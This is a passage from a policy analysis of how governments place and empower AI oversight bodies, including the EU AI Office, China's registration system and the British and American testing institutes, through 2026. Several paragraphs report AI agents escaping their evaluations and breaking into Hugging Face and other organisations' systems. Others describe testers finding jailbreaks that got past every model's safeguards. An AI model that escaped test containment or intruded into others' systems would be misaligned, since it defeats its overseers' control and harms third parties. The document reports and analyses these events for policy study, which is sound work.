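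### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents model developers, the companies under supervision.

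One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title causes some confusion because companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. Under Article 91, however, the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information. A simple request to a model developer therefore looks binding, though a company would have some grounds to dispute this.

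Most of the attention has gone to incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

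In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the Commission's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI as an early test of the new powers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported an investigation, which was probably too strong. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The October stories describe questions on the same subjects as the August letters, so they may be about those letters rather than a new round of requests.

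The Commission asked another round of questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the earlier questions and that the Office was analysing the replies, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

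Developers are legally required to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents had been doing, which limits what a legal duty to report can reveal.

The companies may also dispute whether the law applies. Some legal experts say it does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply to the test itself, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts rejected that argument, the Office could lose its authority over the kind of incident that has worried it most.

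By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order to withdraw a model and no fine. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission used all of these powers. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

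The lack of fines is weak evidence of timidity, because little more than three months had passed since the first letters, a short time for a regulator to reach a fine. The Office's workload may be a better reason for concern. On 2 December, the Office and national authorities also began enforcing a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

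### China's registration system

The Cyberspace Administration of China is a state body that also serves, under another name, as the office of the ruling Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping has chaired. This gives it one of the most direct routes to the top leadership of any regulator.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's main power over AI comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms. In practice, developers of public chatbots submit their test results to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes them to the national administration. Developers can launch their chatbots after registration. The administration had registered 346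 services by the end of March 2025. It can order providers that break the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service, and it can have foreign services blocked.

A public chatbot in China generally stays off the market until the administration registers it, whereas a model in Europe can go on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to act. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback is therefore no launch in China and a launch in Europe. A Chinese official can delay a developer by doing nothing, which gives the developer a strong reason to accept changes.

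The Chinese power under the 2023 rules applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so it does not cover research, internal use or services offered only abroad. A developer could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it in its own laboratory without registering it.

The tests also had different priorities from those of AISI or CAISI. Technical requirements from February 2024 listed 31 risks and called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The first group of risks concerned content contrary to "core socialist values", and others included discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The requirements contained much less about whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its operators. The administration can stop a launch, but the system was built mainly to control the content chatbots produce.

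Despite its closeness to the party leadership, the administration could not write the rules alone. It issued the 2023 measures with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy. Companies and other ministries both had reasons to want the softer wording, and outsiders can't tell which of them brought it about. But the change fits the argument that even a central body needs the cooperation of departments with their own resources.

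### Central bodies and ministers without release power

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it and all ministers are members. The headquarters draws up a national plan that the ministries are expected to follow.

However, the Act contains no fines and no power to stop a launch. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then advise or guide the companies involved, which have a general duty to cooperate. The Japan AI Safety Institute is housed separately, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the industry ministry. A tester there who found a dangerous flaw could report it to a prime ministerial body higher up, but neither the tester nor that body could forbid the release.

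South Korea separates the AI adviser closest to the president from the minister who holds most of the legal powers over AI. President Lee Jae-myung created the post of senior secretary for AI in his own office in June 2025. The secretary advises and coordinates, while the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives most of the legal powers to the minister of science, who runs a line department and also holds the rank of deputy prime minister.

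Under that Act, developers of the largest systems must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct the breach.

An order to stop a breach might keep a model off the market if the launch itself broke the law, but this is much narrower than a general power to forbid releases. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is also small, at 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The fine is unlikely to make a large developer comply, though the developer might do so to keep good relations with the government.

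Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025. Solomon joined the cabinet as a full minister, unlike Narayan in Britain, but he got no department to run. The industry department houses the AI policy officials, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the programme that pays for public AI computing. Solomon therefore has the rank to argue in cabinet but depends on a department that also serves another minister.

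He also has no law to enforce. An earlier government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have created powers over some AI systems and penalties for companies that broke the rules, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Uuk reports that Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The United Arab Emirates has had an AI minister longer than any other country in the table. Omar Al Olama became minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017, when few governments had an AI strategy. His portfolio later grew to include the digital economy and remote work. He has worked close to the prime minister's office and has promoted AI use across the federal government.

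Decisions about large data centres have depended more on Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. In January 2024 it set up its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council under Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, who also chairs the AI company G42. An Emirati developer seeking chips might need Tahnoun's support more than the AI minister's. Having a dedicated minister for nearly a decade has given the country continuity, but his title alone is little evidence of who controls the compute.

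France splits responsibility for AI between the centre of government and a line ministry. Its minister for AI and digital affairs is a junior minister attached to the economy ministry. In January 2025, the government created INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security, as a network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and a national testing laboratory. INESIA has no legal personality of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and security steers it jointly with the economy ministry.

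The European Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models under EU rules, so France's INESIA could not acquire them by moving closer to the prime minister. French officials who want a model withdrawn under these rules have to persuade the Commission, though a French evaluation could be valuable evidence.

### Centre and line departments compared

The grid sorts bodies rather than countries, because Japan and South Korea have one body at the centre and another elsewhere.

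| | Release power | No release power |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Cyberspace Administration of China, for public services | AISI in Britain; Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters; South Korea's presidential AI secretary; the Emirati AI minister; INESIA in France, which the economy ministry also steers |
| Line department or an agency under one | EU AI Office, through Commission decisions; South Korea's science ministry, in a limited form | CAISI in the United States; the Japanese, Korean and Canadian safety institutes; Canada's AI minister; France's AI minister |

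Some of these choices are debatable. The Cyberspace Administration could count as a regulator with its own field, which would leave the top left cell empty. A stricter reading of the Korean law would move the science ministry to the right.

The two clearest cases of release power have very different placements, so an office does not need to sit beside a government's leader to have that power. Most of the central bodies in the grid lack it. Being at the centre may help an office obtain a law granting the power, but the grid cannot show this because it records only current arrangements. In the EU, legislators wrote the power into a statute, and the Commission then put the office into an existing directorate-general. Britain moved AISI to the Cabinet Office without such a statute, and the institute still depended on developers' consent.

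There are too few cases for statistical analysis, and the countries differ in many ways besides placement. China's political system would give a regulator great leverage over companies wherever in government it was placed. Large developers don't want to lose the EU market, so the Commission's letters carry more weight than identical letters from a small country would.

Laws and decrees also leave out much of what determines influence, such as CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. They cannot show whether 40 safety staff are enough to examine the work of several large developers, or whether the Commission would risk a dispute with Washington by ordering an American model off the market.

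The power to demand a model's weights may change what developers do even if it is unused, and a company may also cooperate without any legal duty. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel such access. The AI Act might therefore have considerable influence even without fines, though Anthropic might have made the offer without the Act.

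The start of enforcement offers an unusual chance to separate the effect of legal power from that of placement. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the right to compel answers and access, while the Office stayed in DG CONNECT under the same executive vice-president. If developers gave the Office earlier access or fuller answers after that date, the new powers would be a more likely explanation than its location. The attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier complicates the comparison, because it may have made companies more forthcoming anyway. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of developers' answers in the compliance dialogues before August with their replies to the formal requests on the same subjects.

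## The British record, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI safety office has held three positions in government since 2023. It began as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister, then spent more than two and a half years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. It could not compel developers to do anything in any of these positions, so legal power, the most likely rival explanation for an office's influence, stayed the same while placement changed.

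In those years, Britain also had three prime ministers, AI models became far more capable, and the American government took a closer interest in who could test them.

### A taskforce that reported to the prime minister

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. Its staff worked in DSIT, but its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to Sunak as well as to the science secretary. In four months the taskforce built the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

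On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed as chair and kept the taskforce's outside advisers. Ministers gave the institute the mission of preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its first task was to set up ways to test models before launch, so the taskforce had probably not made such tests routine.

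The government did not claim that the taskforce had led any company to fix a safeguard or change a launch date. The taskforce left behind its team and some goodwill. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly welcomed the new institute, and AISI's access to models has depended on that kind of cooperation ever since. A prime minister who can invite company heads to a summit is better placed to win that cooperation than an official in a ministry, which supports the access argument. But Sunak had created DSIT earlier the same year and had chosen AI safety as the subject of the summit. Under a prime minister that keen, a taskforce with an ordinary reporting line might have done as well.

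### AISI inside the science department

No Act of Parliament protected the institute, but Labour kept it after defeating Sunak's government in the general election of July 2024. This fits de Figueiredo's model of agencies that both main parties value.

Its remit was easier to change. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a written statement, recorded in the Lords as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). Kyle said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the institute's work did not centre on bias or discrimination. But Sunak's government had listed "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks the institute would explore. Kyle could narrow the emphasis with a statement because no statute defined the remit.

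Kyle also announced that AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that a new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. AISI could plan this work from a science ministry, so it did not need to sit at the centre of government to work with other departments. The announcement covered only plans, however, so it is not evidence of how readily those departments cooperated.

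The institute also had a personal link to Downing Street before it moved. From August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister, then Keir Starmer, on AI. The difference between the DSIT years and what followed is therefore smaller than an organisation chart would suggest. If influence depends on access to the head of government, some of the benefit should have appeared nearly a year before July 2026.

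The best evidence of AISI's influence in this period concerns safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites DSIT's annual report for the claim that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. DSIT was reporting on its own institute, but OpenAI gives the claim some support. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company said its voluntary work with the two institutes had strengthened its safeguards. It mentioned joint attacks on its protections against biological misuse and quick exchanges to fix the flaws that testers found. OpenAI benefits from looking cooperative, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat, but it had little reason to invent flaws in its own products.

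In December 2025, AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

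Developers also employ their own testers, so AISI's contribution to that improvement is hard to estimate. A fair estimate would need a comparison with similar models that AISI had not tested, and the department offered none.

AISI's influence in these years extended beyond the companies to other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. An institute's ability to share software this way does not depend on which department houses it.

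Neither DSIT nor OpenAI reported that AISI's findings had delayed a launch. AISI continued to get models early, including Anthropic's original Mythos model in April 2026, but developers still made the release decisions.

### The new reporting lines

Burnham divided DSIT's work among three places. Science and innovation went to the enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and AISI went to the centre of government.

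The UK government described AISI's new location in two ways. Its fact sheet of 22 July put the institute in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* put it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), a new body that houses 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Under the later description, AISI belongs to the same organisation as the prime minister's staff. The difference may only be loose drafting, and it does not affect AISI's powers.

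| Person or body | Position from July 2026 | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Vallance | Chair of the AI Taskforce; no longer a minister | The prime minister, directly |
| AI Taskforce | A unit in the OPMC, alongside Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state | Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and Narayan |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister of state in the Cabinet Office and BIST; leads the AI Taskforce; attends cabinet | Presumably Haigh in the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, in BIST |
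| AISI | Part of the Cabinet Office or the OPMC | The OPMC; the government named no individual in July |

The cabinet secretary is the most senior civil servant. The entry for Narayan is inferred from the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), which lists his joint post.

Vallance, who had been science minister until that week, chairs the taskforce that Narayan leads. He can take a disagreement straight to Burnham, while the taskforce's staff answer to Narayan and Romeo. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reported the same reporting lines. If Vallance wanted to spend money on AI in hospitals and Narayan wanted to spend it on computing, Burnham would have to decide, because the published arrangements would not settle the matter.

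The change also had a mixed effect on AI's standing in cabinet. Until July, the science secretary, a full member whose own department had staff working on AI, could speak for it there. Now a specialist minister with AI in his title attends cabinet, but he is not a full member and shares both his departments with more senior ministers.

On the day it announced AISI's move to the centre, the government also announced that the Investment Security Unit would move from the Cabinet Office to BIST. The unit screens company takeovers for national security risks, and ministers can legally block the deals it examines. The centre therefore gained an office that could test models but not stop them, while losing one whose advice ministers could enforce by law. Narayan also has a post in BIST, which may give him some contact with the unit's work.

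The Taskforce's purpose is mostly economic. The government asked it to transform public services and spread growth across the country, as well as to direct AI strategy. AISI's new colleagues at the centre of government are therefore people whose success depends on getting more organisations to use AI, much as the EU's enforcement staff work beside colleagues who promote AI.

### The dispute over breaking up DSIT

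Ministers justified the change by arguing that a strong unit clearly accountable to the prime minister can get results that ordinary departments cannot, as the Vaccine Taskforce did during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also argued that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy", so responsibility for them belongs in the departments that deal with business, culture and public services. The first argument supports concentrating responsibility for AI, while the second supports spreading responsibility for the technologies around it across departments.

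Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, concedes that DSIT struggled at first to get its way with other departments, which is probably the best evidence for the government's side. She argues that by 2026 it had recovered from the disruption of being set up, and that Burnham could have fixed any remaining weakness by backing it. DSIT could also consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption in the civil service, while the government's AI incubator belongs to the Government Digital Service, which moved to the culture department, where Narayan has no post.

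*Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, by her colleagues at the Institute for Government, was more favourable. It took Narayan's attendance at cabinet as a sign that Burnham was treating AI as a strategic priority and bringing it closer to the centre of government. It also noted that nearly all the ministers in BIST had come from its predecessor departments, which reduced the disruption. But it said that it was unclear how the ministers would divide the work, and that Vallance's appointment complicated the arrangement.

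Most of this criticism is about digital government and coordination, and less of it applies to AISI. The institute moved as a whole, and by early September it had tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. The reorganisation evidently did not stop testing. If it drove away staff or slowed research, the effects would take longer to appear.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the move had brought no new powers, a criticism that bears more directly on AISI. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise observe that only legislation could give AISI a right to test models.

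Narayan did not rule out a law, telling an audience at Imperial College London in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech he compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But AISI has no equivalent of the inspectors' legal right to enter mills, as its experts need a developer's permission to examine a model.

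### How AISI lost access and got it back

AISI's dependence on permission became a problem within weeks of the move. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version of its most powerful model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners without AISI having tested it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations got access.

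The Cabinet Office answered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations based in the United States, and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model.

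On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). According to CNA, the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

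Accounts differ on whether the request was new. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", but a Bloomberg report in Business Standard called it a change of policy. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits Bloomberg's account better, although American officials may have finished with Astra before AISI received it.

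It is also unclear whether AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the loss to the request, but news of the withholding came before news of the request. Anthropic may have kept the new model within the United States in September without being asked, because the American government had barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

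British ministers then lobbied. Narayan later described several weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering the King held for AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the aim was to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after his lobbying.

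Narayan announced the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Narayan said, when asked how long the access would last, that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

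Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks earlier, and Narayan did not make clear in his announcement whether it had ended. The only model he named was from Google, which the reports of ONCD's request had not mentioned.

### What placement explains about the episode

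Narayan's position may have helped in the talks. American officials and company heads probably listen more carefully to a minister who attends cabinet and whose prime minister has made AI a theme of his diplomacy. Burnham promoted AISI at the United Nations that same week. A minister in the Cabinet Office could presumably also coordinate with Downing Street faster than one in a separate department.

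But a science secretary could also have lobbied, and with full cabinet rank. The sequence of events doesn't prove that lobbying worked, either. Executive Order 14409 had already envisaged a head start of up to 30 days for American officials. If ONCD's request applied that idea, British access would have returned once the American review ended, whatever Narayan did, and 17 days is well within the limit. The Telegraph's and Narayan's accounts of a reversal count against this reading, though Narayan had an interest in taking credit.

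Placement does not explain why AISI lost access in the first place. Around the beginning of September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Its department and minister were the same in both cases, so the difference must be due to the companies or Washington. The American restrictions in June came while AISI was still part of DSIT, and they covered foreign nationals wherever they worked. American testers could examine models that AISI could not, even though the American office, CAISI, belongs to an agency inside a line department, which is the weaker position on the access argument.

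The resource argument explains the British case better. Companies under American jurisdiction held what AISI needed, and moving to the Cabinet Office gave AISI nothing new that those companies or the White House wanted.

A British law might not have solved the problem either. AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If so, the European Commission also lacked access, despite its new enforcement powers. Those powers may not cover a model that its developer offers only to American partners. A British law that covered only models sold in Britain would have the same gap. A broader law could make access a condition of selling any of a developer's models in Britain, but the government would have to be willing to lose those models if the developer refused.

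### From October to December

In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had tested a pre-release version, so its access to OpenAI's models had continued or resumed. The institute published its findings on 1 December. Both Astra models had completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a fictional research company's computer network. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

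AISI had planned to use the test for several months, and de Zoete said he had expected the series to last much longer. This was an awkward result for an institute that Sunak's government had founded to prevent surprise, though AISI was open about it. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test does not show that they could break into a well-defended company. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had carried out original security research, which it had not seen earlier models do.

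The tests did not stop the release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said it launched the model with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests and required extra security checks for wider access. AISI may have influenced these measures, but OpenAI did not link them to any AISI finding.

There is better evidence that AISI's findings reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He received the Zero Energy results before they became public. AISI's directors also wrote to him about the wider risks, and he asked them to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before Parliament's Liaison Committee. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) supplied the central claim of his evidence. He read out the directors' view that "AI capabilities could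 advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they called highly uncertain. They also warned that safety techniques had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The committee may matter more to Narayan than Narayan's own seat at cabinet. Burnham also promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, including checks on developers by independent experts.

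Burnham announced no AI bill and no new power for AISI. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security, would bring data centres under tougher rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement includes no duty to submit models for testing.

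AISI's access to Burnham in November could be a benefit of the move, and the timing gives this view some support. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times report that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. If so, he moved AISI to the centre before he cared much about AI, and its warnings may have helped to change his mind. But Narayan says Burnham gave him his cabinet seat out of concern about AI's risks, which suggests that Burnham already cared about them.

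A cyberattack makes it harder to choose between these accounts. In late November attackers disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that they had used AI tools. The journalist Tom Ough, also quoted in The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. After such an attack, a prime minister would probably read a letter about AI whichever department sent it. AISI's technology chief was also already advising Starmer from inside DSIT in 2025.

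Anthropic's case shows how easily British influence could be overstated. Burnham spoke to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 November. Two days later, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The report does not connect the two events. Amodei had reasons of his own, since he had already called on governments to "pace the frontier" in September, and the delay concerned development rather than a launch date that AISI had challenged.

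Comparing AISI's record before and after it joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026 is a poor way to judge the effect of the move. Anthropic excluded AISI for the first time after the move, which would suggest that being at the centre of government reduced its access. Four months after the move, the prime minister's evidence to Parliament included AISI's warnings, which would suggest greater influence. A new prime minister, a change in American behaviour and a new generation of models could explain both. AISI also received another £120 million in the autumn Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The new arrangement had barely settled by the end of November, when AISI's website still described the institute as part of the science department.

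## The American record, 2023 to 2026

The American government kept its AI testers at NIST, while Britain moved its own to the centre of government. The director of the American testing centre, CAISI, answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. From April 2026, officials close to President Trump took more control over who ran CAISI, what it published and how the government would test models.

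### A new president inherits the institute

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service notes. He kept the institute, although no statute set out its tasks. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. The centre kept testing models.

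This is a fairly good test of placement, because Trump inherited the office and left it where it was despite having different priorities. CAISI's survival somewhat supports Moe's idea that an agency lasts longer in a friendly part of government, since a standards agency full of scientists is probably friendlier than most. But the centre was small and the companies it tested liked it, so Trump had little reason to abolish it.

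The larger change came in the spring of 2026, under the same president. Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says such models threw the administration's hands-off strategy into disarray. CAISI kept its place in the government, but people near the president now cared about its work.

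### Four months of White House intervention

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April 2026 after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Burns's removal may therefore be weak evidence of how the White House would have treated a director from another company.

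In May NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security. No report suggests the agreements themselves ended.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR.

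About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and head of ONCD, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI kept testing models internally but stopped publishing reports. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publication when the Associated Press wrote about it in November. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. This formally puts the centre one step closer to the commerce secretary, but a part-time director has probably not gained it much influence.

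Lutnick may have invited some of this intervention. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a senior Commerce official told The Information that around April Lutnick had asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. If so, the secretary agreed to share control, and the White House did not simply overrule his department. But a Commerce official had reason to describe it that way, since the alternative was to admit that Lutnick had lost control of part of the department.

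### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order divides the testing of frontier models among several agencies, and NIST has one of the smallest parts. The most important agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and belongs to the Defense Department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian networks.

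| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design a classified test of cyber capabilities and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | ONCD, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials |
| Examine a covered model before release | "The Federal Government"; the order names no agency | Nobody named |
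| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

The NSA's director must therefore hear from the White House's cyber and science officials before classifying a model, but does not have to hear from NIST or CAISI. The classification depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

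The order is less clear about who does the testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the NSA as administering the benchmarks, but under the order's text, three agencies share responsibility for the process. The Congressional Research Service also found the technical roles unclear. This left room for CAISI to do some of the work, and Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards.

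The government's 30 days with a model come before trusted partners get access, and the partners may get access long before the public launch. If a developer plans to let banks and power companies use a model from 1 March and the public from 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January. The developer could also offer officials only a week, and the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public launch.

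A developer does not even have to ask whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray nevertheless points out that the order sets up substantial procedures for examining models before release. A later administration could keep those procedures and ask Congress to make them mandatory.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its 15 listed recipients include the national cyber director and the treasury secretary but not the commerce secretary. A recipient list is weak evidence of influence, but the Journal also found that a passage on AI threats named security officials and left out CAISI.

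Section 5 of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick used one of them to do what the order's voluntary framework could not.

### The block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later Lutnick sent the export-control letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models.

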